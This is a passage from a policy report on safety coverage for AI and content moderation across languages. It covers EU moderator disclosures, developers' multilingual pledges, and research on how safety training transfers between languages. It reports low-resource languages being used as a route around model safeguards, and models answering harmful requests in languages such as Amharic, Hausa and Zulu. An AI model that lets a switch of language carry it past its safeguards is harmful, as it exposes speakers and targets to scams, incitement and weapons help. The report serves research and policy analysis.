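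The European Commission later imposed a common template, and platforms published the first reports using it in February 2026, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

### Staffing after disclosure

According to Reuters' *Musk's X has a fraction of rivals' content moderators, EU says* (2023), regulators hoped that publishing the numbers would shame X into hiring more moderators. The table covers X's and TikTok's early reports. X's figures come from The Daily Dot for 2023, X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) for early 2024, and a later X report for April to September, apparently of 2024. TikTok's figures come from *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024).

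| Moderators for | X, late 2023 | X, early 2024 | X, mid-2024 | TikTok, late 2023 | TikTok, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,294 | 1,535 | 1,117 | 2,334 | 1,498 |
| German | 81 | 59 | 69 | 837 | 597 |
| French | 52 | 52 | 67 | 650 | 634 |
| Spanish | 20 | 29 | 15 | – | – |
| Italian | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Polish | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Dutch | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Latvian | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 10 |
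| Croatian | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 8 |
| No particular language | – | – | – | 413 | 1,508 |
| Total | 2,294 | 1,726 | 1,275 | 6,287 | 6,354 |

(A dash marks a missing figure. The zeros for X include languages that it left off its list, and some smaller groups are not shown.)

X's total number of moderators fell by 44 percent in about a year. The drop in English is partly due to a change in counting, because X first counted every moderator as an English speaker and later counted each person once, under a primary language. Its mid-2024 report lists secondary languages separately, with 41 people for Spanish and one each for Polish, Latvian and Croatian. Dutch is on neither list, although X had 5.1 million logged-in users in the Netherlands.

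TikTok's total number of moderators barely changed between the two reports, but the number assigned to English, German and French fell by 1,092, while the number assigned to no particular language rose by 1,095. TikTok may have moved moderators to reviewing images and profiles, or only changed how it classified them.

TikTok's moderator numbers for small languages were not especially low relative to population. It had six moderators for Estonian, or about four per million people in Estonia, compared with about six per million for German in Germany and Austria. But six people working 40 hours a week can keep only one or two on duty at any time, so a small language needs more moderators per speaker than a large one to get the same protection at night. For Maltese and Irish, TikTok reported one or two moderators in its first report and none by early 2024.

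Staffing has since fallen at TikTok too. The company reported 3,738 moderators in August 2026, according to Social Media Today, while its EU audience had grown from about 150 million to 189 million. The number of moderators per million users therefore fell from about 42 to about 20.

Disclosure did not stop these cuts, though it may have made them smaller. There is no good comparison group, and platforms published no comparable figures before the duty began, so nobody can tell whether they hired people in time for the first reports.

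The disclosures did make independent research possible. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combines the staff numbers with estimates of how much people post in each language, based on 375 million tweets and about 26,000 YouTube videos. On X, Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although there were 78 times as many Italian posts. YouTube did much better, with more moderators per unit of content in most EU languages than in English.

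The study estimates that about 16 million X users, 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users in the EU live in countries where the platform has no moderator for the national language. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the study counts an unreported language as having no moderators and many of these users post in English. On X, the neglected languages average 31 percent of tweets in the countries where they are official.

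### The platforms' objection to counting moderators

Platforms argue that counting moderators by language misrepresents how they work. Much moderation needs no language skills, such as checking photographs for nudity or removing spam. Moderators often speak several languages, so the same person can be counted more than once, and Google warned readers not to add its numbers together for this reason. Meta pointed out that staff outside Europe also handle Spanish and Portuguese posts, and X's teams serve the whole world rather than just the EU.

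The latest transparency reports support these complaints. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators who worked in no particular language, without explaining what they did. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, and X listed slightly more English speakers than moderators.

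Automation makes the counts even harder to interpret. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. A platform could therefore protect Estonian users better even after cutting its Estonian-speaking staff, if its software had improved enough.

But the argument works better for nudity and spam than for threats or ethnic slurs, whose meaning depends on local usage. In its 2024 report, TikTok itself described some problems as "highly localised in terms of language and region". And if software now does most of the moderation, its error rate in each language matters more than the number of staff, but most platforms have not properly reported these error rates either.

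### Accuracy by language

The common template includes three measures: accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct; precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules; and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Trujillo and colleagues collected each platform's overall figures and checked whether the platform had also broken them down by language.

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
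|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | All 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| X | 7 languages | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TikTok | By country | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Snapchat | By country | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pinterest | None | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | By country | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

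(In one passage, Trujillo and colleagues say instead that LinkedIn reported by country.)

Facebook's accuracy can be near-perfect even if it misses almost half of the harmful posts, because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, a filter with Facebook's precision and recall catches 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly flags about 22 harmless posts. It still classifies about 99.95 percent of all posts correctly, compared with 99.9 percent for a filter that never flags anything.

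YouTube's figure would mean that its systems caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations in user content but nearly all of those in ads. An unusual definition seems likelier than a failure on that scale, but outsiders cannot check. A common template evidently does not ensure that platforms measure the same thing.

Measuring recall properly also requires someone who knows the language to read a sample of posts, including those the filter passed, and decide which ones break the rules. A platform with no Dutch speakers cannot do this reliably in Dutch, and automated judges have the weaknesses that the ten-language exercise exposed.

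Earlier, X used appeals as its indicator of accuracy. In mid-2024, users contested 6.3 percent of its automated decisions to limit the reach of hateful posts in Dutch and 3.1 percent of those in English. X reversed 62 percent of the contested Dutch decisions and 57 percent of the English ones. Appeals can reveal posts that X restricted by mistake, but not threats written in Dutch that it left online.

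Outsiders also lack figures on moderators' workload in each language. The EU has a public database in which platforms record each moderation decision, but the field for the language of the post is optional. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com filled it in. Without that information, nobody outside TikTok can tell how many posts a day its six Estonian moderators dealt with.

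### Enforcement

The clearest case of enforcement over language is a May 2024 letter in which the European Commission demanded details and internal documents about X's moderation staff. X had cut its moderation team by almost 20 percent since its first report and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7, according to the Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024).

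On May 31, X corrected the report. The new version listed 1,726 moderators, down from the 1,849 Social Media Today had quoted, with at least one moderator for each of nine EU languages. The request may have prompted the correction, but it did not lead to lasting growth in the team. X's next report listed 1,275 moderators, whose primary languages included seven EU languages.

The Commission could fine X for answering the request with false or incomplete information. A platform with no Dutch moderators does not break the reporting rule as long as it discloses this. To punish the shortage, the Commission would have to show that X had failed to reduce a serious risk, which is much harder than proving that a figure is missing from a report. An AI developer under a similar reporting duty could report that it had done no safety testing in Hausa and still comply.

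The Commission has pursued other matters under the Act but does not appear to have fined any platform over language coverage. In December 2025, for example, TikTok made binding commitments about its advertising archive, and its other open cases concerned recommendation systems, age checks, data access, the protection of minors and elections, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Even the reporting rules seem loosely enforced, since Trujillo and colleagues found significant compliance problems at all eight platforms.

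### Languages outside the duty

The duty improves on market incentives by treating Maltese and German alike. But it depends on a language's legal status in the EU rather than on how many people speak it or the danger they face. Catalan has more speakers than Danish but is not an official EU language, so platforms need not report on it. In its first report, Google listed moderators working in Catalan, Basque and Breton under "Unknown".

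Platforms sometimes volunteer figures for other languages, but they can also stop publishing them. X reported 27 Arabic-speaking moderators and two Hebrew-speaking ones in early 2024, then left both languages out of its next report. Relative to the amount of content in each language, X had assigned about 7 percent as many moderators to Arabic as to English.

The duty also does not cover Burmese or the four languages in a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American digital rights group: Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. No EU rule requires platforms to publish precision and recall for low-resource languages, measured against tests that local people have defined, as *Think Outside the Data* (2025) recommends.

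Facebook's performance in Kenya suggests that the problems in Myanmar were not unique. *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) recounts how the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove submitted ads containing explicit hate speech before Kenya's 2022 election, and Facebook approved them. Some of the ads were in Swahili and some in English, so a lack of Swahili moderators cannot fully explain the approvals. Facebook may have reviewed Kenyan ads poorly in any language.

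## The New Delhi commitments and what AI developers do now

AI developers' best-known promise about languages is voluntary. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a group of them agreed to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. Unlike the EU's reporting duty for platforms, the promise isn't restricted to European languages. But each company decides which languages to test in, how to test, and whether to include safety tests.

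### What the companies promised

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on February 19. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) names 11 signatories, of which seven are international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* omits Amazon and Cohere from its list. Neither list includes a Chinese company or xAI, which makes Grok. China endorsed the summit's general declaration, a separate agreement among governments and international organizations.

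Under one of the two commitments, the companies will publish anonymized AI usage statistics by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs. The other commitment is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* reports that the companies will evaluate their systems' multilingual capabilities in some languages and cultural contexts. They may choose which systems to evaluate and which tests and tools to use. They will also work with local organizations to develop tests for underrepresented languages. As reported, the commitment includes no list of languages, minimum score or completion date. The Geneva deadline applies only to the usage statistics.

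The stated aim of the language commitment is better performance for users around the world, although Fortune (2026) described the pair as "safety commitments". A company could apparently meet this commitment by checking how well a chatbot answers school questions in Hindi, without testing whether the chatbot will help someone commit fraud in Hindi.

The Asia Group expects the companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary, G7-backed system in which organizations describe how they reduce the risks of advanced AI. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of reports for the Brookings Institution and found that the framework's flexibility allowed many kinds of organizations to take part. That flexibility could also let one company describe its tests in Hindi and another describe quite different tests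 in Portuguese, so that readers could not compare them.

In March 2026, the framework was due for revision, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). In a new version, the OECD could ask every company to list the languages in which it has tested safety.

### The Gates Foundation's pledge

Several of the same companies joined a larger commitment in September. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 initial signatories, including governments, charities, universities, language organizations and AI developers. Six of the 11 New Delhi companies signed directly, as did the OpenAI Foundation. Meta, Cohere, Gnani and Soket are not on the list. The French developer Mistral is on it, although it appears on neither list of New Delhi signatories.

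| | New Delhi commitment on languages | Gates Foundation pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Goal | Test AI systems in more languages and cultural contexts | Let 3.4 billion more people use AI in their own language and voice |
| Languages named | None | None |
| Deadline | None | Five years |
| Minimum safety score | None | None |
| Tracking | Companies expected to report through existing channels | A secretariat will track each signatory's commitments |

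(The New Delhi column follows the accounts by Millennium Post and The Asia Group.)

The secretariat could make the Gates pledge easier to enforce, at least by embarrassing signatories that break it. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that the foundation may also nudge partners to fill large gaps. But the signatories have not yet decided how to govern the coalition and have given themselves a year to do so.

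The signatories promise to reach people "safely", which the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* explains in terms of privacy, consent and data sovereignty, meaning a community's control over data about it. These protections matter to people who record their voices for a data set, but they don't prevent a chatbot from writing a scam in those people's language. The signatories also want to set benchmarks and ensure that developers use them, but mainly to measure progress toward access. One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), has gone further by calling on the developers in the group to test their systems in low-resource languages (CODI, 2026).

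Better language data would still prevent some harm. Pollard cites an example from a Gates Foundation report in which a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken and a model translates this as having "thrown away water". A clinic relying on that translation could miss the start of labor. Ordinary work to improve a model's language skills should correct such errors, even if it isn't labeled safety work.

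But a model that understands a language better can also give more harmful answers in it, as Grok did in Amharic. A campaign to make models fluent in many more languages could cause the same problem on a larger scale unless developers extend their safety training at the same time.

Some developers are already working with local experts on tests. Anthropic announced evaluations with three organizations working in India (Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI) around the time of the summit, according to The Asia Group. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, built a set of tests called Samiksha with India's community health workers. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the health workers explained which terms patients use and how long they want answers to be. A translated test would miss these details,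 though Samiksha seems to test mainly whether health answers are useful, not whether models refuse dangerous requests.

### Safety results in system cards

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. System cards are the natural place to publish safety results for each language, but they also contain other language results that are easy to mistake for evidence of safety.

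In its summary of the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic lists multilingual tests among the model's capabilities, next to software engineering and health care. A Hacker News commenter's summary of the Claude Fable 5 *System Card* gives scores of 93.2, 92.9 and 90.5 percent on GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE, three multilingual tests made up mostly of multiple-choice exam questions. A model with such scores evidently understands the languages well and should seldom misread a request, but the scores don't show which requests it will refuse.

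Counts of safety reviews have a similar limitation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* states that the company supported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year, but readers cannot tell from that total whether any of the reviews took place in Swahili.

A July 2026 brief from the industry's Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report separate results for each language, type of harm and testing method, along with how often human graders disagreed. Developers should check an automated judge separately in each language before relying on it. They should also test the model and the finished product separately, because either the model's own training or the filters around it may fail in a language, and the two problems need different fixes.

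Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a system card reports only an average of 97 percent safe answers across 15 languages. The model could have scored 99 percent in 14 of them and 69 percent in the last. The average would not show that speakers of the last language get unsafe answers 31 times as often as speakers of the others.

The results would also need frequent updates. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because the New Delhi commitment has no schedule and lets each company choose which system to test, a company could honor it with results for a model it is about to replace.

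### Three tiers of language coverage

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include most of the large American developers, published an unusually frank brief five months after the summit. The Forum stated that safety training rarely takes place outside English and, where it does, covers only a handful of languages with plenty of data. It also proposed a way to decide which languages to test, but only for two kinds of danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and advanced cyberattacks.

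No testing program can cover the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests dividing them into three tiers. High-priority languages would get full coverage, a further group basic coverage, and low-resource languages a safety floor and some targeted research funding.

Developers would choose the high-priority languages by five criteria:

- the number of speakers
- the presence of groups that might misuse the model
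- the variety of language families
- the variety of scripts
- the availability of resources

These criteria can conflict. Hausa would rank high for its number of speakers but low for its available data. Amharic has fewer speakers, but its script would add more variety than Hausa, which is usually written in Latin letters. The Forum doesn't weight the criteria or sort any languages itself, so two developers could follow its advice and produce quite different lists. Choosing languages with available resources also tends to favor those that developers already cover, although elsewhere the brief counts a lack of resources and weak existing safeguards as reasons to cover a language.

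The Forum wants tests of a model's safeguards to cover more languages, because an attacker can use any language, even one that few people normally use with the model. A language spoken by 50,000 people may need little testing for everyday use but still be worth checking as a way around the safeguards.

It would be hard to test whether a model meets even a modest minimum standard for safety coverage. The Forum wants testers to measure how much a model adds to what a person could achieve without it, so they must know what that person could find through an ordinary web search in the same language. They also need experts who understand both the language and the weapons or hacking techniques. There may be a few such people for Hausa and perhaps none for Igala. Export-control laws can further restrict who is allowed to see the questions. The Forum suggests that governments' AI safety institutes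 bring the experts together and provide secure facilities, which would move part of the cost from developers to taxpayers.

The brief doesn't specify how safe a model must be to meet the floor, and it doesn't require any company to adopt the tiers. It also excludes most of the harms that *AfriGuard* and similar tests cover, such as local fraud. A language could therefore reach the highest tier while its speakers were still exposed to scams and incitement written by the same model.

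### Why developers might act without payment

Developers have their own reasons to improve safety in languages that bring in little money now, and most of the evidence comes from India. Microsoft is investing $17.5 billion there, its largest investment in Asia, on top of an earlier $3 billion. Google has committed $15 billion to an AI center in Visakhapatnam, and Anthropic has opened its first Indian office, in Bengaluru. These companies also face local competition. At the summit, Sarvam introduced two language models that handle 22 Indian languages. A foreign company that neglects Tamil or Marathi could lose future customers to Sarvam.

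The prospect of growth can even lead companies to fund work on dialects. Pollard reports that Google has funded Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across all of India's districts. But these investments are weaker evidence about safety than they seem, because a data center can serve businesses that work in English, and speech recordings mainly help a model understand its users. Companies that expect growth will first fund what attracts customers.

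Reputation is another reason. Facebook hired Burmese-speaking reviewers after international condemnation, though its expected revenue from Myanmar had changed much less than its publicity. Companies may also want to be seen doing good when no scandal threatens. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year, $200 million partnership in health, education and economic mobility. Anthropic described it as part of its work to extend AI's benefits in areas "where markets alone will not," as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Forms $200 Million Partnership With the Gates Foundation*.

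The partnership will support public data for African languages, which any rival may use. The data alone would make this a poor investment for Anthropic, but the company also gets public recognition that its rivals cannot share. Anthropic's half of the contribution consists of technical staff and credits for using Claude, Dastin reported for Reuters. This gives it a commercial interest too, because organizations that build services on the free credits may later become paying customers.

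A safety failure damages a company's reputation only if somebody notices it. Journalists and researchers can embarrass a company over failures in Swahili, for which good tests exist, but they are less likely to do so over a language with no test set and few speakers in the international press. Signing a pledge also earns praise immediately, whereas the testing costs money later and may produce bad publicity.

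The incentive of self-protection applies to the most languages, but a developer can close a safety gap cheaply without doing much for the people who speak the language. It could translate each request into English and run an English filter, which might catch a request for a bomb recipe but miss a local slur. Or it could make the model refuse more often in that language. Where few users pay, the company would lose almost no revenue by doing this and its safety scores would improve, but speakers would lose a useful tool.

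Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write a false rumor in Oromo to provoke violence between two districts in Ethiopia. Most Oromo speakers have low incomes, so expected market growth gives a developer little reason to prepare for this. Foreign journalists probably wouldn't trace the rumor to a chatbot, and an attacker in another country would have no use for it. A developer might still pay for safety work out of conscience or at a funder's request, but the usual business reasons are weak here, as they are for local harms in many other languages.

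### A first step or a new label

Bhatia and colleagues, who work on digital rights, see the New Delhi commitments as an advance. They call the language commitment the first of its kind and credit it to years of work by researchers and campaigners. Before the commitment, a developer that tested only in English broke no promise. Campaigners can now ask each signatory which languages it has tested and publish its answer, or report that it gave none.

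They also worry that testing could become "a mere box-checking exercise". They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of users appear in only one set of tests. A company could run only those tests and consider the language covered. For example, it might run a general test of Tagalog when people in the Philippines need someone to check the advice on reproductive health they get from the model.

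Sofia Olofsson, who is more pessimistic, criticizes the recent push for multilingual AI, including the summit discussions, for treating exclusion as a shortage of data. Companies then collect more recordings, add languages and publish higher scores, while the communities have no say in how their data is used or what counts as a working system. Olofsson calls this "performative multilingualism", and on this view the pledges describe an old gap in more flattering terms.

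The criticism is strong on who defines success, because the New Delhi signatories choose their own languages, tests and systems and so can avoid the ones likely to embarrass them. It is less convincing as a general account of what has happened since. Signatories of the Gates pledge promise consent, data sovereignty and local ownership, and they include Masakhane, the network of African language researchers that Olofsson holds up as a model. Community control of data would also not be enough to make a chatbot safe. A community could own all its recordings and still receive an untested model, and somebody would still have to pay for the safety training and the grading by native speakers.

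Bhatia and colleagues propose a more direct remedy for self-chosen tests. Outsiders would run the tests, and companies would regularly publish detailed results. Some developers already give researchers special access to their models, but the companies decide who gets it, so Bhatia and colleagues also want legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. These proposals would partly conflict with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep the most sensitive tests private. There is good reason to keep weapons tests private, because the questions themselves could help an attacker, but much less reason to do so for tests on scams or ethnic slurs.

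Outsiders have begun to write such tests. In March 2026, the mobile industry association GSMA and Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, invited data scientists to look for safety failures in African languages and conversations that mix languages. The results will go into a safety test that anyone can reuse, which will give developers a starting point for keeping their New Delhi promise in those languages.

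## What the cases share and where a language differs from a disease

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, suggests prizes and advance market commitments as models for producing language data, which no single company has much reason to pay for. Whether these would also work for safety coverage depends on how well they worked for medicines and how closely a language resembles a disease. The table compares the schemes described so far.

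| Scheme | Did activity rise? | Was it additional? | Who or what gained most? | Did the intended people benefit? | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan Drug Act | Yes, 68% more new trials than expected | In part; about 43 of 72 yearly trials would have started anyway | The more common rare diseases | Some did, often at very high prices | It fell by more than half after three years |
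| Tropical disease voucher | Perhaps in early research; no clear rise in larger trials | Seldom; moxidectin is the best case | Finished or nearly finished products | Often late, or at high prices | Unclear |
| Voucher for rare diseases of children | Yes, from phase 1 to phase 2 | Probably some | Drugs that may sell well anyway | Not established | Congress let it lapse in 2024 and revived it in 2026 |
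| Vaccine purchase commitment | Yes, from 3 million to 150 million doses a year | Unknown, but faster than rotavirus vaccine | Vaccines close to completion | Yes, nearly half of young children in eligible countries | Yes, for the ten-year pilot |
| Reward for testing drugs in children | Yes, over 300 studies in ten years | Largely, but often far overpaid | Best-selling drugs | Yes, through better labels, often late | It slowed, probably as untested best-sellers ran out |
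| Requirement to test drugs in children | Yes, 479 label changes by 2021 | Probably; no clean measurement | New drugs without an exemption; newborns least | Late; 60% of studies finished after ten years | Yes, it applies to each new drug |
| EU reporting on moderators | No lasting rise | Unknown | Official EU languages | Unknown | X and TikTok both cut staff |
| AI developers' language pledges | Too early | Too early | Languages the companies choose | Too early | Too early |

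### Patterns across the schemes

Rewards mostly went to work that was already close to paying for itself. If developers were offered a similar reward for safety coverage, they would probably cover Swahili long before Oromo or Igala.

Several schemes also had their largest effect early, while companies still had shelved drugs to finish or test. An evaluation of the Orphan Drug Act after three years would have greatly overstated its lasting effect, so a funder of safety coverage should not judge a program by its first round of claims.

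The vaccine commitment reached the most people, and it was the only reward that companies earned by delivering a product. This comparison somewhat favors the commitment because Gavi also had billions of dollars to buy the vaccine.

The duty to test drugs in children achieved much more than the EU's duty to report moderator numbers. The FDA could require studies and had some influence over companies that needed its approval, whereas a platform could comply with the EU rule by reporting that it had no moderators for a language.

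### The model is already in use

A patient with an untreated disease has no drug, but a Hausa speaker can usually already use a chatbot. Developers do not always intend their models to be used in these languages. Peppin and colleagues note that Mistral claims to support only a handful of languages, yet people rely heavily on its models in other languages.

The closest medical parallel is therefore the testing of drugs that children already take. Duties are more promising here because the product already exists, so a regulator can identify it and its seller. But if a duty applied only to languages that a developer claims to support, the developer could avoid it by shortening its list, while people went on using the model in the languages it dropped.

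Rewards are harder to design when people already use a chatbot, because a government that pays for it has to make sure it is buying an improvement.

### Coverage has to be renewed

An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. Improving a model can also undo earlier safety work. *Tongue-Tied* (2025), a study covered by *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, found that teaching a model a new language can weaken its safeguards even when the training data is harmless.

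Some of the work can be reused for the next model. Neuwinger and colleagues used the same prompts and sample answers to train several families of models. But their second round of training used comparisons between each model's own answers, so they had to generate new pairs for every model (58,272 for one of them). Filters may last longer because they are separate from the chatbot, and a developer could keep one when replacing the model. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter for African languages that performs about as well as some models 30 times its size.

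Safety coverage must be renewed with each release, and this weakens the case for one-time rewards like a voucher. A funder could pay for a safe model that the developer soon withdraws. A duty that applies to every release fits better, provided the developer must complete the work before the release.

### How far safety training carries over

A drug for one disease seldom treats another, and when it does, the company usually needs a separate trial. Safety training, however, can improve a model's behavior in languages it didn't cover. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models in English and 43 other languages, and also tested them in 16 languages missing from the safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

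| Model | 43 trained languages, before and after | 16 untrained languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

These averages reflect languages such as Catalan and Welsh more than commercially neglected ones. Ten of the 16 untrained languages are European, and only Hausa and Zulu come from sub-Saharan Africa. After training, Apertus still answered 6.9 percent of harmful requests in Hausa and 9.7 percent in Zulu, compared with an average of about 1.4 percent in the other 14.

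Training can also have the side effect of making models refuse more harmless requests in the languages it includes. Apertus went from refusing none in Yoruba to 27 percent, and Olmo went from 0.3 to 45 percent in Swahili. Some of the figures for single languages are based on few answers.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested how well refusal training in English alone carries over to other languages (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, 2026). They took two Llama models whose refusals had been deliberately removed and retrained them in either English only or 12 European languages. Before retraining, the larger model gave harmful answers 68.7 percent of the time in six lower-resource languages, including Slovenian and Latvian. Training in English alone reduced this to 9.1 percent, and training in all 12 languages reduced it to 0.8 percent.

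The smaller model did better with English alone (3.3 percent) than with all 12 languages (6.0 percent). The 12-language training set was also 12 times as large, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more languages from that of more data. English training accounted for most of the improvement in both models, but a developer could not have predicted how much of the problem would remain.

Safety training in large languages seems to help small ones more than the reverse. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller model in one language at a time, English gave the safest results across all the languages, and Latvian and Lithuanian gave the least safe. A funder that wanted the widest benefit from each dollar might therefore choose a large language, even though large languages usually need the money least.

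*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* identifies the main limit as how much text in a language the model was trained on before safety training began. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. In the models it examined, prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so it does not prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

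Stronger models may have overcome much of this. Azime and colleagues scored how well models handled risk in ten African languages and in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while the much older Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favored Luna. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI trained Luna for safety in these languages or whether its English training carried over. A funder would need to know this before paying OpenAI for the result, because the improvement might have happened without payment.

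### What the next language costs

Several methods use transfer between languages to save money. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) sorted 100 languages into eight groups according to how similarly a language model represents them. They trained a filter on 13 of these languages, one or two from each group, and offered it for all 100. They report strong results in low-resource languages, but their tests outside English used machine translations, which rarely contain local harms.

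In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) copied parts of a model trained for safety in English into models specialized in other languages, with no further training. This made the models' answers safer without much loss of general ability. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that needs harmful questions in several languages but no sample answers, which removes another expense.

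None of these methods replaces people who know the language. In simplified form, the yearly cost of coverage in one more language is

c = h + (1 − t)s

Here h is the cost of native speakers' work on local harms, grading and complaints, s is the cost of training and filtering from scratch, and t is the share of the training and filtering that carries over from other languages.

Suppose, in the invented example from the first section, h is $0.3 million of the $1 million cost and s is the other $0.7 million. If 90 percent of s carries over, coverage costs $0.37 million. Language B, where coverage brings in $0.4 million, becomes profitable without a subsidy. Language C brings in only $0.04 million, so it would go uncovered even if all the training carried over.

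Real figures for h are scarce. International Policy Digest reports that India's Bhashini program spent about $6–7 million on data sets for 22 languages, or roughly $300,000 each. That figure is second-hand, and the money paid for general language data, not safety work. The smallest languages may need investment at an even more basic level. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026) points out that many lack the digital foundations for building any training data.

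Transfer between languages makes duties more promising because it lowers the cost of complying in each additional language. With rewards, one payment may improve safety in several languages, but a fixed sum for each language would overpay a developer whose training already provides most of the safety coverage there. Money for native speakers' work is less likely to be wasted in this way.

### Attackers can choose the language

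A neglected disease mainly harms the people who catch it, but attackers anywhere can exploit the least protected language. After both rounds of training, Neuwinger and colleagues' version of Olmo answered about 3 percent of harmful requests on average. In Amharic it answered 23.1 percent, up from 5.8 percent before, even though the training data included Amharic. Better comprehension may be part of the reason, as with Grok.

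For dangers such as weapons and hacking, a program that covers 50 languages but omits one may give little protection. This is a reason to require coverage in every language a model can use, rather than offer rewards that developers may decline. It also gives rich countries a selfish reason to require or fund coverage in languages that few of their citizens speak. For local rumors and slurs, the comparison with a neglected disease still holds.

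### There is usually no approval queue

A priority review voucher is valuable because a company cannot sell a drug until the FDA has reviewed it. Most AI laws let a developer release a chatbot without waiting for a regulator's permission, so a faster review would be worth nothing. Exclusivity would also work badly, because if one company had the sole right to offer a safe chatbot in Hausa, Hausa speakers would lose access to every other safe one.

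Rewards for safety coverage would therefore have to take another form, such as cash, tax credits or public contracts, and legislators would have to fund them. Duties are also weaker without an approval process, because a regulator that cannot delay a release has to rely on penalties afterward. Drug companies' late studies in children show that such penalties may do little to deter them.

### Safety has no accepted endpoint

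Before a drug trial begins, the company and the regulator can agree on an endpoint, the result that will count as success, such as survival or a cure. People who test AI safety in different languages have no agreed endpoint, and Azime and colleagues found that garbled answers in African languages can be mistaken for safe ones.

Automated judges also differ in what they mark as harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other AI models recheck a sample of answers. Each accepted more than half of the answers that the original judge had marked as harmful, mostly because the original judge was stricter about partial help. If a contract paid developers for keeping harmful answers below 5 percent, the choice of judge could determine who got paid. But all three judges rated the models safer after the full training, so the direction of a change may be easier to verify than an exact level.

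This makes payments for results less promising, and a legal minimum standard for safety has the same weakness. Grants for native speakers' work and requirements to publish test results depend less on an agreed definition of success. A funder could also copy the reward for testing drugs in children by paying for a completed and published safety test in Hausa, whatever the result.

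## Obligations to test, disclose and meet a safety floor

Requirements may suit safety coverage better than rewards do, but current laws barely mention language. EU law makes developers disclose which languages their training data covers. California law makes them list the languages a model supports, and New York law will do the same from January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to test a model's safety in any particular language.

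### European law

The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Enforcement began in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Each developer must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's template (2025) has a field for the languages in that data, "focusing in particular on EU official languages".

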